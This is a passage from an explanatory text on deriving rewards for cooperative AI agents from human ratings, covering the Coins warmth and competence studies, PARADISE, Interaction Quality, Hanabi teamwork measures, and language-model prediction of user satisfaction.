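Each person rated each agent after three separate rounds, which let McKee and colleagues measure how stable the ratings were. In Study 1, agreement across rounds was 0.68 for "warm" and 0.57 for "competent", where 1 means perfect agreement. McKee and colleagues call the ratings highly consistent, but those for competence look only moderately stable, which makes any effect of competence harder to estimate.

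People rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the steady agents as more competent than the trembling ones. They preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish agents, and the trembling selfish agent to the steady selfish one.

McKee and colleagues compared explanations by fitting separate models that predicted preferences from the agents' identities, the player's own score, or the ratings of warmth and competence. They rescaled the five preference answers from 0 to 1, so their model is a version of the feature-based one above that also uses the strength of each preference. The table shows how well each model fits using AIC, where lower is better, and R², where higher is better. AIC penalises each extra parameter and is comparable only within a study. R² is roughly the share of the variation that the model explains. Study 3, described below, used a different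 kind of choice.

| Predictor | Study 1: AIC / R² | Study 2: AIC / R² | Study 3: AIC / R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the agents | 1661.9 / 0.362 | 1608.7 / 0.403 | 372.5 / 0.188 |
| Player's score | 1697.2 / 0.363 | 2049.4 / 0.214 | 390.5 / 0.101 |
| Warmth and competence | 1611.2 / 0.436 | 1510.4 / 0.496 | 356.2 / 0.242 |

The ratings predicted preferences best every time, even better than knowing exactly which agents a person had played with. This is possible because the ratings also reflect how each person's own rounds went.

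Score was still a useful predictor, particularly in Study 1, where players lost two points whenever their partner took one of their coins. Study 2 changed the points, so score depended more on how many coins the player picked up and less on how the partner behaved. This is probably why it did worse there.

In Study 1, one extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 2.23. The logarithm of 2.23 is 0.80, so a one-point lead in warmth had as much effect as the gap between Partners A and B in the kitchen example. On the rescaled answers, that lead moves the prediction from 0.5 ("no preference") to 0.69, just short of "prefer". In Study 2, an extra point multiplied the odds by 2.63.

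McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024), in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, the journal version of the paper, also put warmth, competence and score into a single model. The odds ratios below are for an increase of one standard deviation, which makes the three predictors comparable:

| Predictor | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 3.02 | 5.56 | 2.27 |
| Player's score | 2.13 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
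| Competence | 0.85 | 0.80 | No significant effect |

### Why competence counted against an agent

In Studies 1 and 2, the more competent of two agents was less popular once the model took warmth into account, although McKee and colleagues had expected people to prefer competent agents. An extra point of competence multiplied an agent's odds of being preferred by 0.78 in Study 1 and 0.81 in Study 2. In Study 1, an agent that led by one point on both qualities would therefore have a 0.63 predicted probability of being preferred, compared with 0.69 for an agent that led by one point on warmth alone.

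McKee and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The instructions may have made people think of Coins as a contest, so that they saw selfish play as skilful. The effect may also be specific to these four agents, or people may tend to see an incompetent partner as especially warm.

The ratings give some support to the idea that people mistook selfishness for skill. In Study 1, people rated selfish agents 0.32 points more competent than prosocial ones, compared with a 0.53-point advantage for steady agents over trembling ones. So a good part of what people called competence may have been efficiency at taking their coins. If so, it would make sense that participants preferred the clumsier of two agents that took their coins. One person felt "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent, while another felt bad about taking points from a prosocial agent that was "too nice".

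Lost points can't fully explain this, because competence still had a negative effect when the model included score. People didn't dislike competence in every respect, though, since their written comments at the end of Study 2 were slightly more positive about the agents they had rated as more competent (p = 0.037).

If the conflict of interest is responsible, the effect should disappear when everyone has the same goal. Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, provide some evidence that it does. They showed 90 people simulated teams of ten small robots that had to find a hidden area and gather there as quickly as possible. They created 125 teams by varying the robots' speed, spacing and time spent broadcasting the location. Each person watched 15 teams and rated how warm and competent each one was and how much they preferred it.

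Here competence had the strongest effect, with an estimate of 0.92 for an increase of one standard deviation. The estimates for warmth and finishing faster were 0.74 and 0.12. However, these people only watched and had nothing to lose from a competent team. In a second experiment, 16 people each controlled one of the robots, but Miyauchi and colleagues asked them about joint effort instead of preference. The comparison with Coins therefore can't separate the effect of a shared goal from the effect of watching instead of playing. I expect competence to help in most cooperative tasks, but a designer who uses a competence rating in a reward should first check the sign of its effect on preference.

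### Keeping a partner or playing alone

Studies 1 and 2 measured stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer when asked. Saying "prefer A" has no consequences for the person answering, and people may give the answer they think the researchers want. Study 3 measured revealed preferences by giving people a choice with consequences.

McKee and colleagues recruited 301 new people, who each played one round with a randomly selected agent and then gave the same four ratings of their partner. They learned only afterwards that there would be one more round, which they could play alone or with the same partner. They then played that round as they had chosen, and the points counted towards their bonus.

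A designer can also use this question to see whether people find an agent better than no partner at all. Comparisons between agents cannot show this, because people could prefer an agent to all its rivals and still prefer playing alone. Playing alone acts as another option with its own utility, so the log-odds of keeping an agent equal U(agent) − U(alone).

Each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of keeping the partner by 2.10. As in the earlier studies, people favoured the prosocial agents, and they favoured the trembling selfish agent over the steady one. Competence had no significant effect on the choice. McKee and colleagues wrote in the 2022 paper that warmth and competence both remained significant in Study 3 after accounting for score, but the journal version gives p = 0.44 for competence.

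McKee and colleagues see a "close correspondence" between stated and revealed preferences and conclude that stated preferences are informative about people's choices. That seems right for the agents as a group, because different people, answering a different question with money at stake, favoured the same kinds of agent.

The studies can't show how often a person's stated preference matches their choice, because no participant gave both. Each participant in Study 3 met only one agent, so they couldn't say which of two they preferred. McKee and colleagues had good reasons for this design, since people who meet several partners may get tired, and the order of the partners may influence whether they keep the latest one. But people in Study 3 also played with their partner for one minute instead of three, and compared it with playing alone instead of with another agent. Either change could explain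 why Study 3 found no effect of competence, as could having only one choice per person instead of the six comparisons in the earlier studies.

In a more direct test, each person would play with two agents, say which one they prefer, and then choose one for a final paid round. The result would be the share of people who chose the agent they said they preferred.

### Five ways to share the targets

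*Human-AI Collaboration* uses a questionnaire closer to the usual kind, with eight statements followed by a forced choice between two agents. In its game, targets worth different numbers of points drift across a circular arena. The player clicks on a target to send their avatar to intercept it, while an AI partner controls a second avatar. The first avatar to reach a target removes it, and the aim is to maximise the team's score.

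All five agents planned their route with the same algorithm, which considers sequences of up to three targets. They differed in how they took account of the player:

- Ignorant went after the most valuable sequence, even if the player was already heading for one of the targets.
- Omit left out the player's chosen target and anything the player would catch on the way.
- Divide did the same and also stayed in the half of the arena away from the player.
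- Delay was a version of Omit that paused between targets for about as long as the player did.
- Bottom-Feeder was a version of Omit that went for the least valuable targets.

The analysis covered 287 people. Each played three-minute rounds with two of the agents, rated both on seven-point scales, and chose the one they preferred to play with. Everyone did this twice with the same two agents, once with at most five targets on screen and once with at most 15. The agents had new names and colours the second time, and the researchers didn't tell people that the agents were the same.

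People preferred every other agent to Ignorant. With few targets, they chose it in 20% of its pairings, although its teams had the highest average score. They chose Bottom-Feeder in 67% of its pairings and Omit in 65%. With many targets, Divide led with 68%, while Bottom-Feeder fell to 44%. Picking up low-value targets helps when there are few targets, because it leaves the valuable ones to the player, but it wastes time when there are many.

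These percentages also allow a rough check of the Bradley-Terry model. Fitting it to the ten pairings with few targets, assuming equal numbers of people played each pair, gives Omit and Bottom-Feeder a utility about 1.7 above Ignorant, and Delay and Divide about 1.1 above it. The fitted model predicts that 63% of people would choose Omit over Delay, but 77% did. This is the model's largest error, but it could easily be chance, because each percentage comes from only about 29 people.

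In the feature-based model, a small gap between the two scores predicted people's choices, but neither score did. People seemed to mind falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When there were few targets, people also rejected agents that "stole" targets the person was already pursuing, and this was the strongest effect among the game measures.

Score may still matter, because the researchers calculated the gap from the same two scores, so the three features overlap. Neither score added much once the model included the gap, the steals and how often the players' paths crossed. In Hanabi, Siu and colleagues likewise found that the team's final score only weakly predicted which AI teammates people preferred.

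The weights estimated from the questionnaire answers differed for each number of targets. The Bayes factor in brackets measures how strongly the data support including a statement in the model. Values above 3 count as moderate evidence and values above 10 as strong evidence.

| Statement | Weight with few targets | Weight with many targets |
|---|---|---|
| The bot and I were a team | 1.34 (7,407) | −0.03 (1.4) |
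| The bot was competent | −0.17 (1.4) | 0.07 (1.5) |
| I understood the bot's intentions | 0.39 (2.9) | 0.42 (5.2) |
| The bot understood my intentions | 0.50 (5.0) | 0.82 (42) |
| I contributed more to the team's performance | −0.31 (2.7) | 0.09 (1.6) |
| The bot was easy to play with | 0.01 (0.9) | 1.01 (291) |
| The bot was fun to play with | 0.12 (1.1) | 1.72 (239,769) |
| The bot had a similar playing style to mine | 1.26 (5,292) | 0.69 (28) |

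I doubt that people's priorities changed as completely as the results suggest, from wanting a teammate when targets were scarce to wanting fun when targets were plentiful. People who feel that an agent is a good teammate probably also find it fun and easy to play with, and when ratings are correlated, it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. A small change in the data can shift most of the weight from one statement to another. The results are more convincing for the statements that the bot understood the player's intentions and played in a similar style, because these mattered in both conditions. Competence did not matter in either condition.

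The order in which people met the agents also affected which one they preferred. With many targets, the questionnaire model's β₀ was 1.07, so for two agents with identical ratings, the model predicts a 75% chance that a person preferred the one they met first. The researchers balanced the order across participants, so this shouldn't favour any particular agent.

The researchers repeatedly fitted the model to 90% of the choices and predicted the rest. Using the game measures, it predicted 62% of choices correctly. Using the ratings, it predicted 84% correctly with few targets and 81% with many. Based on the published percentages, a rule that always picks the more popular agent in each pair would be right about 70% of the time, though this figure is slightly too high because the rule has already seen the choices it predicts. Even so, the five game measures seem to have missed much of what distinguished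 the agents, while the ratings seem to have captured that and something about each person's experience.

### When one feeling drives every answer

In all of these studies, the same person rated the agents and chose among them, usually within minutes. Someone who enjoyed a round might rate the partner as warm, competent and fun, and then choose it for the same reason. Psychologists call this a halo effect. The ratings would then predict the choice very well without explaining it.

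The Coins results count against the simplest version of this idea, that ratings of warmth and competence both just reflect liking. If they did, both should have predicted preferences positively, but competence predicted them negatively in two studies, so people were clearly distinguishing between the two qualities. The swarm results are easier to explain as a halo, because both ratings had large positive effects and the same person gave all three answers about each team. Miyauchi and colleagues varied the order of the questions, but a general liking for a team could still affect all the answers.

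Warmth is harder to separate from liking than competence is. People who call a partner "well-intentioned" may partly mean that it was nice to play with. The statement "The bot was fun to play with" is even closer to "I prefer this bot", so some of the 81% accuracy with many targets probably comes from people answering nearly the same question twice.

Study 3 deals with part of the problem. Since the choice affected people's pay and their next minute of play, they had a reason to choose the partner they wanted, whatever they thought the researchers wanted. They also rated the partners before they knew about the choice, so they couldn't have adjusted their ratings to justify it. But even when the choice is real, a general dislike of a partner can lead someone both to rate it as cold and to leave it.

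Money could also have influenced both the ratings and the choice of partner. In Study 3, the player earned two points each time a partner collected one of its own coins, so keeping a prosocial partner also helped the player earn a larger bonus. McKee and colleagues accounted for the player's score, but the score from a single minute is an unreliable predictor of the next. A rating of warmth may have better predicted how many coins the partner would leave.

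One way to break the link is to change warmth directly instead of asking people to rate it. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026) manipulated the warmth and competence of human and AI partners in an experiment with 400 US residents. They measured trust with a trust game, a standard experiment in which a player decides whether to trust somebody else with money. People trusted the AI partners less than the human ones, especially when warmth was low. This supports the view that warmth itself affects behaviour, though trusting a partner with money isn't the same as wanting to play with it again.

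Another way is to have some people rate the agents and others choose between them, so that one person's mood can't affect both answers. Four or five agents are too few for this, because many qualities would correlate with their popularity by chance. The swarm data would suit it better, because at least ten people rated each of the 125 teams. Half of each team's raters could supply the warmth ratings and the other half the preferences.

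A halo effect does little harm if the aim is only to predict which agent people will choose. It matters much more to a designer who wants to improve an agent, because raising a rating that follows from liking may not make anyone like the agent more. For that designer, the safest evidence from Coins therefore concerns the behaviour that McKee and colleagues controlled themselves. In Study 3, they assigned agents to participants at random, and participants rated the agents trained to leave their partner's coins alone as warmer and chose to keep those agents more often.

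## Predicting questionnaire scores from logged behaviour

In Coins and in the target-catching game, people's ratings of an agent predicted their preferences better than measurements from the game did. But people can rate only a small fraction of the rounds that an agent trains on. Researchers can instead collect questionnaires once, fit a model that predicts each person's score from the log of their session, and use the model's predictions as the reward for new sessions.

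In the kitchen game, such a model might predict a partner's rating from the number of soups delivered and the number of times the partner blocked the player, both of which software can count in simulation. The log has to contain what people cared about, and the relationship between logged behaviour and ratings has to hold for agents that nobody has rated. Training makes that relationship less likely to hold, because it keeps producing agents that behave in ways no rated agent did.

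### PARADISE

The best-known version comes from research on spoken dialogue systems, which help callers with tasks such as finding a train. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) discusses a comparison of two agents that gave out Italian train times. One agent asked callers to confirm each detail. The other repeated what it had understood in its next question, and callers corrected any mistakes. The confirming agent completed more tasks, but its conversations were about twice as long, and it was unclear which difference mattered more.

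PARADISE settles this with the callers' questionnaire answers. It models performance as a weighted sum:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success. It compares the information that the agent and the caller ended up with to the information the task required, and corrects for chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. A κ of 1 means every detail was right. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of "repairs", which are utterances used to correct a misunderstanding. The function N converts each measure into standard deviations from its average, so the weights are comparable. Linear regression then finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict the callers' satisfaction.

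Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data for 16 callers. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, and together they explained 92% of the variation in satisfaction. It excluded the number of utterances because conversations with many repairs were also long. With these weights, a fully successful conversation with 30 repairs scores between −0.4 and −0.5, and one with no repairs scores about 1.5. The quicker agent had the higher average score, although its callers completed less of the task.

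Walker and colleagues wrote that satisfaction ratings "no longer need to be collected" once researchers have the weights for a formula. They also warned against applying the formula to other agents or tasks before checking which factors carry over.

Results from real conversations have been less clear-cut. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied PARADISE to the TOOT system and found that satisfaction depended most on how well the system recognised speech, followed by task success (weight 0.33) and elapsed time (−0.14). *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that a formula fitted to novices' conversations could not predict experienced users' ratings. Confirmations that reassure first-time callers may well annoy people who call every day. The survey also reports that formulas transferred much better to TOOT than to another system, ANNIE.

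### A music player trained on predicted ratings

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, used a version of PARADISE as a reward, an idea they credit to Walker, Fromer and Narayanan (1998). They wanted a music player that drivers could operate by speech and touch, but had no working system to collect data from, so six people secretly played the part of the system while 21 others used it in a driving simulator and filled in questionnaires.

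The score they chose to predict was task ease, the average of two items: "The task was easy to solve" and "I had no problems finding the information I wanted." Their regression gave:

Task ease = −20.2 × dialogue length + 11.8 × task completion + 8.7 × multimodal score

The multimodal score is the average of four questionnaire answers about how the system combined speech with the screen. A simulation couldn't collect these answers, so Rieser and Lemon fitted curves that predict the score from the number of songs presented. The predicted score was highest for about 15 songs on the screen and negative for four or more songs read aloud.

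They trained a policy on this reward in about 20,000 simulated dialogues. Then 17 people did 12 tasks each, half with the trained policy and half with one that copied the average behaviour of the human operators. People rated the trained policy higher on task ease (5.51 against 4.78) and were more willing to use it in future (4.68 against 3.86). Its dialogues were slightly shorter, and the lists it showed averaged about 9 songs instead of 52.

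This is a good result for a formula that explained only 14% of the variation in task ease. Predicting one person's rating is harder than training a policy, because training depends only on which behaviour raises ratings on average, and differences between individuals mostly cancel out over many dialogues. The right behaviour was also easy to learn, since a driver can't read a list of 52 songs. But users compared the trained policy only with the copied one. Without a comparison to a policy trained on a simple hand-written reward, such as a bonus for finishing and a small penalty for each turn, the test can't show how much the questionnaire contributed.

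Conversations that go wrong tend to run long, so length predicts low satisfaction in a formula like this even if callers don't mind length itself. An agent that learns to avoid long conversations might then skip a question that the caller would have welcomed. Walker and colleagues acknowledged that the success measure is also incomplete, since an agent gets the same κ for suggesting a slow train as for suggesting an express.

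Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs and the Impact on Dialogue Policy*, raises more practical objections. PARADISE requires data on whether the task succeeded, but outside an experiment the system usually can't determine what the caller wanted. Asking real callers to complete a questionnaire is rarely feasible. Even with the answers, researchers have to decide how to combine them into a single reward.

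### Interaction Quality: asking experts instead

Ultes's alternative is Interaction Quality, a score that experts assign to recorded conversations. Three experts rated 200 calls to Let's Go, a telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh. At each of the 4,885 turns, they scored the quality of the call so far from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied), and the median of their scores became the label. Experts' ratings are easier to predict than callers' ratings because they vary less.

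The model that predicts these labels, called an estimator, works from general signs of trouble. Its inputs include whether the speech recogniser understood the caller, how confident it was, and whether the system had to repeat a question. It has no information about what the caller wanted, so researchers can use it for hotels or laptops as well as buses. The reward is:

R = −T + 5 × (IQ − 1)

T is the number of turns, and IQ is the estimated quality at the end of the call. The reward for a six-turn call is 9 if IQ is 4 and 14 if IQ is 5. The usual reward for such systems is 20 points for success minus one point per turn, which also gives 14 for a successful six-turn call.

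Ultes reports that the best estimator correctly identified an average of 54% of the cases at each of the five quality levels. Guessing would give 20%, and human raters reach 69%. The estimator was within one level of the experts' label 94% of the time. An older way of splitting the data had produced figures as high as 78%, because parts of the same call ended up in both the training and the test data. Such overlap can inflate the results of any model that predicts ratings from logs.

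Ultes then trained policies with each reward on simulated callers, in five tasks that involved finding a restaurant, hotel or laptop. The table gives averages over the five tasks:

| Simulated speech errors | Reward | Task success | Estimated quality | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Task success | 98% | 3.31 | 5.8 |
| 0% | Interaction Quality | 98% | 3.48 | 5.5 |
| 15% | Task success | 92% | 3.02 | 7.1 |
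| 15% | Interaction Quality | 91% | 3.20 | 6.5 |
| 30% | Task success | 83% | 2.78 | 8.2 |
| 30% | Interaction Quality | 82% | 2.97 | 7.7 |

The gain in estimated quality is weak evidence, because the same estimator supplied the reward. Task success barely fell, which is more impressive because the quality reward contained no information about success. Ultes did not test these policies on people, but an earlier study using the previous estimator did include tests on people.

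Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, estimated quality from the words of the conversation instead of the signs of trouble. In a harder version of the bus task, with six details to settle instead of four, simulated callers succeeded 97% of the time with a policy trained on the resulting quality reward and 81% with one trained on task success. One possible reason is that the quality reward distinguishes between bad and very bad failures, so a policy that often fails is still rewarded for failing less badly. But what the estimator had learned from bus conversations didn't transfer to finding restaurants in Cambridge, where a policy trained on its reward succeeded only 44% of the time, against 99% for one trained on task success.

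Expert labels solve the problem of collecting ratings, but the experts are observers, like the contractors who judged short clips for Christiano and colleagues. A policy trained on the experts' ratings learns to produce conversations that look good to experts. A designer still needs callers' own answers to find out whether callers agree.

### Eight Hanabi agents and 241 people

In their 2025 Hanabi study, Siu and colleagues tried to predict people's ratings from games that no human had played. If this worked, a designer could compute the reward entirely in simulation.

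They first had Hanabi agents play one another, with 125 games for each pairing, and calculated measures of each agent's behaviour. They then chose eight kinds of agent for people to play with:

- RandomBot makes random legal moves.
- HolmesBot and SmartBot follow hand-written rules.
- Other-Play and Any-Play learned by reinforcement learning, using methods meant to prepare them for unfamiliar partners.
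- Three agents came from a method called Off-Belief Learning. The first acts only on what the game itself reveals, without guessing at its partner's habits. The other two, from the second and fourth levels, learned on the assumption that their partner plays like the level below.

Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The first game with each was practice. After each set of four games, participants rated the agent on eight statements, using a seven-point scale. Six of the statements made up the teamwork rating: the player and agent had good teamwork, the player understood the agent's intentions, the agent understood the player's intentions, the player trusted the agent to do the right thing, the agent was predictable, and the team would do well in a future game.

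Siu and colleagues give the range of this rating as 0 to 35, which doesn't fit six seven-point items. The sum would run from 6 to 42 if answers are scored 1 to 7, or from 0 to 36 if they are scored 0 to 6. If the mistake is only in the stated range, it doesn't affect the correlations, which don't depend on where a scale starts, but it would slightly change percentages, such as the description of a nine-point drop as 26% of the scale.

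The table shows how each measure correlated with the teamwork rating. All the measures except the first come from games between AI agents.

| Measure | What it captures | r, all agents | r, without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-AI game score | Points the person and the agent scored together | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play | Average score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play, same method | Average score with separately trained agents of its own kind | – | 0.23 |
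| Cross-play, other methods | Average score with other kinds of agent | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Action entropy | How varied its moves are | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Action-response entropy | How varied the pairs of a move and the reply to it are | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Context independence | How far a move has the same meaning whatever the situation | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.22 |
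| Instantaneous coordination | How much one player's move reveals about the partner's next move | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | A clear mistake | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | A clear mistake | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Playing a card known to be playable | A safe point | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Entropy is −Σ p(x) log p(x), where p(x) is the fraction of the agent's moves that are x. It is zero if the agent always makes the same move and highest if it makes all 20 possible moves equally often.

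Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one move and the next, which is zero when the two are unrelated. Siu and colleagues expected people to prefer a moderate amount, since an agent that reacts only to the last move may not plan ahead, so they fitted an upside-down parabola instead of a straight line. A parabola has one more adjustable number than a line and can fit the data more closely, so its values of 0.52 and 0.33 are not strictly comparable with the other figures in the table.

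RandomBot accounts for much of the strength of these correlations, because people disliked it and it is extreme on most of the measures. A designer can rule out a partner that plays at random without a questionnaire, so the right-hand column is more relevant to them.

Without RandomBot, the game score accounts for 4% of the variation in how participants rated their partner, and instantaneous coordination accounts for 11% (both figures are squared correlations). The score's share is surprisingly small, given that participants earned a dollar for every point they averaged.

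The AI-only measures cannot explain why people rated the same agent differently, because each measure has one value per agent and so gives the same prediction for everyone who played with that agent. Some of the unexplained variation is also noise. If these ratings are about as stable as those in the first Coins study, even a perfect predictor of a single rating would reach a correlation of only about 0.75 to 0.82. The correlations for the Hanabi measures are far below that range.

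Siu and colleagues were most surprised that an agent's scores with other AI agents could predict people's ratings of it better than the scores people achieved with it. This may be partly because a participant's score comes from three games and depends on the luck of the cards, while the AI-only scores are averages over many games. Random variation in a predictor weakens its correlation. The finding also depends on whether RandomBot is included. Self-play scores predict ratings better than human scores with RandomBot (0.45 versus 0.35), but worse without it (0.17 versus 0.20).

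### What changed since 2021

In the group's 2021 study, people clearly preferred the rule-based SmartBot to the learned agent, Other-Play, which left open whether they would prefer any learned agent to a rule-based one. The larger study shows that they can prefer a learned agent, because agents trained with Off-Belief Learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings. The problem in 2021 was therefore Other-Play, or agents like it, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

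The comparison between the original two agents is less clear. In 2021, participants strongly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play. Siu and colleagues describe the 2025 ratings of the two as comparable, yet say that this largely supports the earlier finding. The difference may come from the questions, since participants in 2021 compared the two agents directly, while most people in 2025 met at most one of them, and separate ratings can hide a preference.

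The 2021 study could not show whether task score is related to ratings in general, because it compared only two agents with similar scores. The 2025 study compared eight agents and found a weak tendency for people to give higher ratings when they scored more. Agents' scores with other kinds of AI agent (cross-play scores) predicted ratings less well. Other-Play and Any-Play had the best cross-play scores of the eight, but people rated both poorly and scored less with them than with the Off-Belief agents. Designers who select agents by how well they play with a varied group of other AI agents therefore can't assume that people will like the agent they select.

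### Can correlations across eight agents justify a reward?

Siu and colleagues suggest combining these measures with the game score in a reward, and using the correlations to help decide how to weight them. There is too little evidence to do this. Although each correlation used hundreds of ratings, the AI-only measures describe just eight agents, or seven without RandomBot. With seven agents, a measure would need a correlation of about 0.75 with the agents' average ratings to be significant at the usual threshold. The study's very small p-values come from treating each rating as new evidence about the measure, when most are repeated evidence about the same few agents.

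Three of the seven agents also share a training method, Off-Belief Learning. These three have the highest action entropy and action-response entropy, and the lowest context independence and instantaneous coordination. People liked them, so all four measures correlate with the teamwork rating, as would any other trait that only these three share. The data can't show whether people like varied moves or something else that Off-Belief Learning produces.

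The sign of a correlation can depend on which agents are in the sample. Playing a card that is known to be unplayable loses the team one of its three lives, yet across all eight agents it correlates with higher ratings (r = 0.33). RandomBot and HolmesBot lose so quickly that they rarely have enough information about their cards to make this mistake. When Siu and colleagues excluded both, the correlation became −0.16. A designer who based the weight on the full sample would reward the agent for losing lives.

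Training also pushes a measure beyond its observed range. Among the seven non-random agents, those with more varied moves (higher action entropy) tended to get better ratings. But a policy that maximizes action entropy chooses all its moves equally often, which is nearly what RandomBot does. Similarly, Siu and colleagues calculate that discarding playable cards 1% more often lowers the teamwork rating by nine points, but none of the seven agents did this on more than about 0.5% of its turns.

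Even if the correlations were reliable, we couldn't use them as the weights for a combined reward. The measures overlap so much that a regression on all of them was unstable, so Siu and colleagues analysed each one separately. Adding up weights from separate regressions would count the same quality several times.

The case for penalising obvious mistakes is stronger than the case for using the other measures, because it doesn't rest on correlations alone. Obvious mistakes hurt the team whoever the partner is, and players often pressed a "questionable move" button after them. The study's findings on the other measures are hypotheses. A designer could test them by training several agents with the same method, varying one measure at a time, and asking new people to rate the agents. Siu and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose reward for teamwork exists, because no measure strongly predicted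 ratings even in a game as restricted as Hanabi.

### Language models that read the transcript

All the methods described so far require researchers to choose what to measure. A large language model can instead estimate a person's satisfaction from the whole transcript. This approach has become attractive because it avoids both questionnaires and hand-picked measures.

Predicted ratings have agreed only modestly with those of real users. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied OpenHands, an agent that writes and fixes software. After each piece of work, the program invited users to rate the agent from one to five stars, and about 5% of sessions received a rating. Three language models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4) read the full records and predicted the ratings with correlations of 0.14 to 0.23. Their predictions were also generally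 lower than the users' ratings. A conventional statistical model with 15 features reached a correlation of 0.29. Its most useful features were the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent pushed its code to the project's repository, which suggests that someone meant to keep it.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tested whether a language model predicts users' ratings better when it has information about them. Ninety people rated 6,474 replies from an assistant that helped them plan meals, gifts, trips and learning. Predictions from a small model, Qwen3-8B, had a correlation of 0.19 with these ratings when based on the conversation alone, and 0.36 with the addition of a summary of the person's earlier ratings and a correction for how generously they usually rate. The model also became better at identifying replies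 that had disappointed the user.

Much of this improvement may come from knowing how generously each person rates. A simple method that reused the user's rating of a similar earlier reply achieved 0.33 without judging the new one. Knowing a person's generosity helps predict ratings across many people, but it is of little use as a reward, because a reward has to distinguish between possible replies to the same person, and that person's generosity is the same for each reply.

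Results for conversations with robots range more widely. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) compared the ratings of five language models with people's own reports and found correlations of 0.18 to 0.65 for satisfaction and 0.46 to 0.72 for enjoyment. More capable models did better, but all five overestimated satisfaction, interest and comfort, with comfort too high by almost a full point on a five-point scale. Stronger models also did better in Wang and colleagues' study, where GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.42 on a smaller group of 20 users. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 relatively poor at the task even with three examples. Newer models may well improve on all these figures, but they still can't detect a reaction that the user never put into words.

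Some reports of higher agreement compare language models with outside annotators rather than with the users themselves. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), language models and annotators judged which of two dialogues the user would find more satisfying. They agreed in 59% of cases, and in 76% when ties were left out. The annotators agreed with each other even less often (47% and 65%). The result shows that language models guess user satisfaction much as observers do, but both could be wrong in the same way.

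Chen and colleagues use their weak predictor carefully. They don't replace the real ratings but add the predictions to them, with a method called prediction-powered inference. For each version of the agent, they estimate average satisfaction as:

Average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

The weight λ is larger when the predictions are more informative. If every prediction is half a star too low, both averages in the brackets are also half a star too low, and the error cancels out. The method requires rated and unrated sessions to be alike. They were mostly alike, although users who gave ratings tended to send more messages.

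Chen and colleagues report that this made their confidence intervals about 40% narrower on average, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.29. In theory, the intervals can shrink to no less than √(1 − r²) of their original width. A correlation of 0.29 would therefore narrow them by at most about 4%, and a 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.8. The reported intervals may be too narrow because the model fitted the sessions in these comparisons much more closely than it would fit new ones, for instance if it had trained on some of them.

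The correction also works only for averages, so it can remove bias from the estimate for a version of the agent but can't identify which sessions the model scored wrongly. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the scores of individual sessions, and the old ratings describe it less accurately as it changes. A designer who trains on predicted satisfaction therefore has to keep collecting some real answers about the latest version and refitting the model to them, as Christiano and colleagues did with their clips.

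## Using the end-of-session answer as the reward when answers are wrong or missing

The simplest way to train on people's answers is to ask one question at the end of a session and base the reward on the answer. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tried this with a telephone agent that helps callers choose among about 150 local restaurants. Callers can narrow the choice by food, area and price range, then ask for a restaurant's phone number, address or postcode.

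Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, asked paid callers, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The reward was the usual one for such systems, 20 points for success minus one point per turn:

R = 20 × S − N

S is 1 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it failed. N is the number of turns, each with one utterance by the agent and one by the caller. In the simplest version, the caller's answer alone determines S.

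Suppose one call ends after 5 turns and the caller answers yes. The reward is 20 − 5 = 15. Another call ends after 12 turns and the caller answers no, so the reward is −12. If the second caller had said yes by mistake, the reward would have been 20 − 12 = 8.

Mistakes like this also change which behaviour earns the most reward. Each turn subtracts 1 point and success adds 20, so the agent should ask an extra question, such as whether the caller said "south", whenever this raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. If one caller in ten gives the wrong answer at random, a successful call earns an average of 18 points before turns are subtracted and a failed call earns 2. Success then adds only 16 points on average, so the extra question has to raise the chance of success by more than 6.25 percentage points. Careless answers therefore push the agent towards shorter calls,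 even if callers misreport successes and failures equally often.

### Forgotten requests and careless answers

In one example from Su and colleagues, a caller is told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The agent suggests Cote and the caller asks for the phone number, but the address never comes up. An objective check against the instructions therefore counts the call as a failure, even though the caller reports success. For this three-turn call, the reward is 17 based on the caller's answer and −3 based on the objective check.

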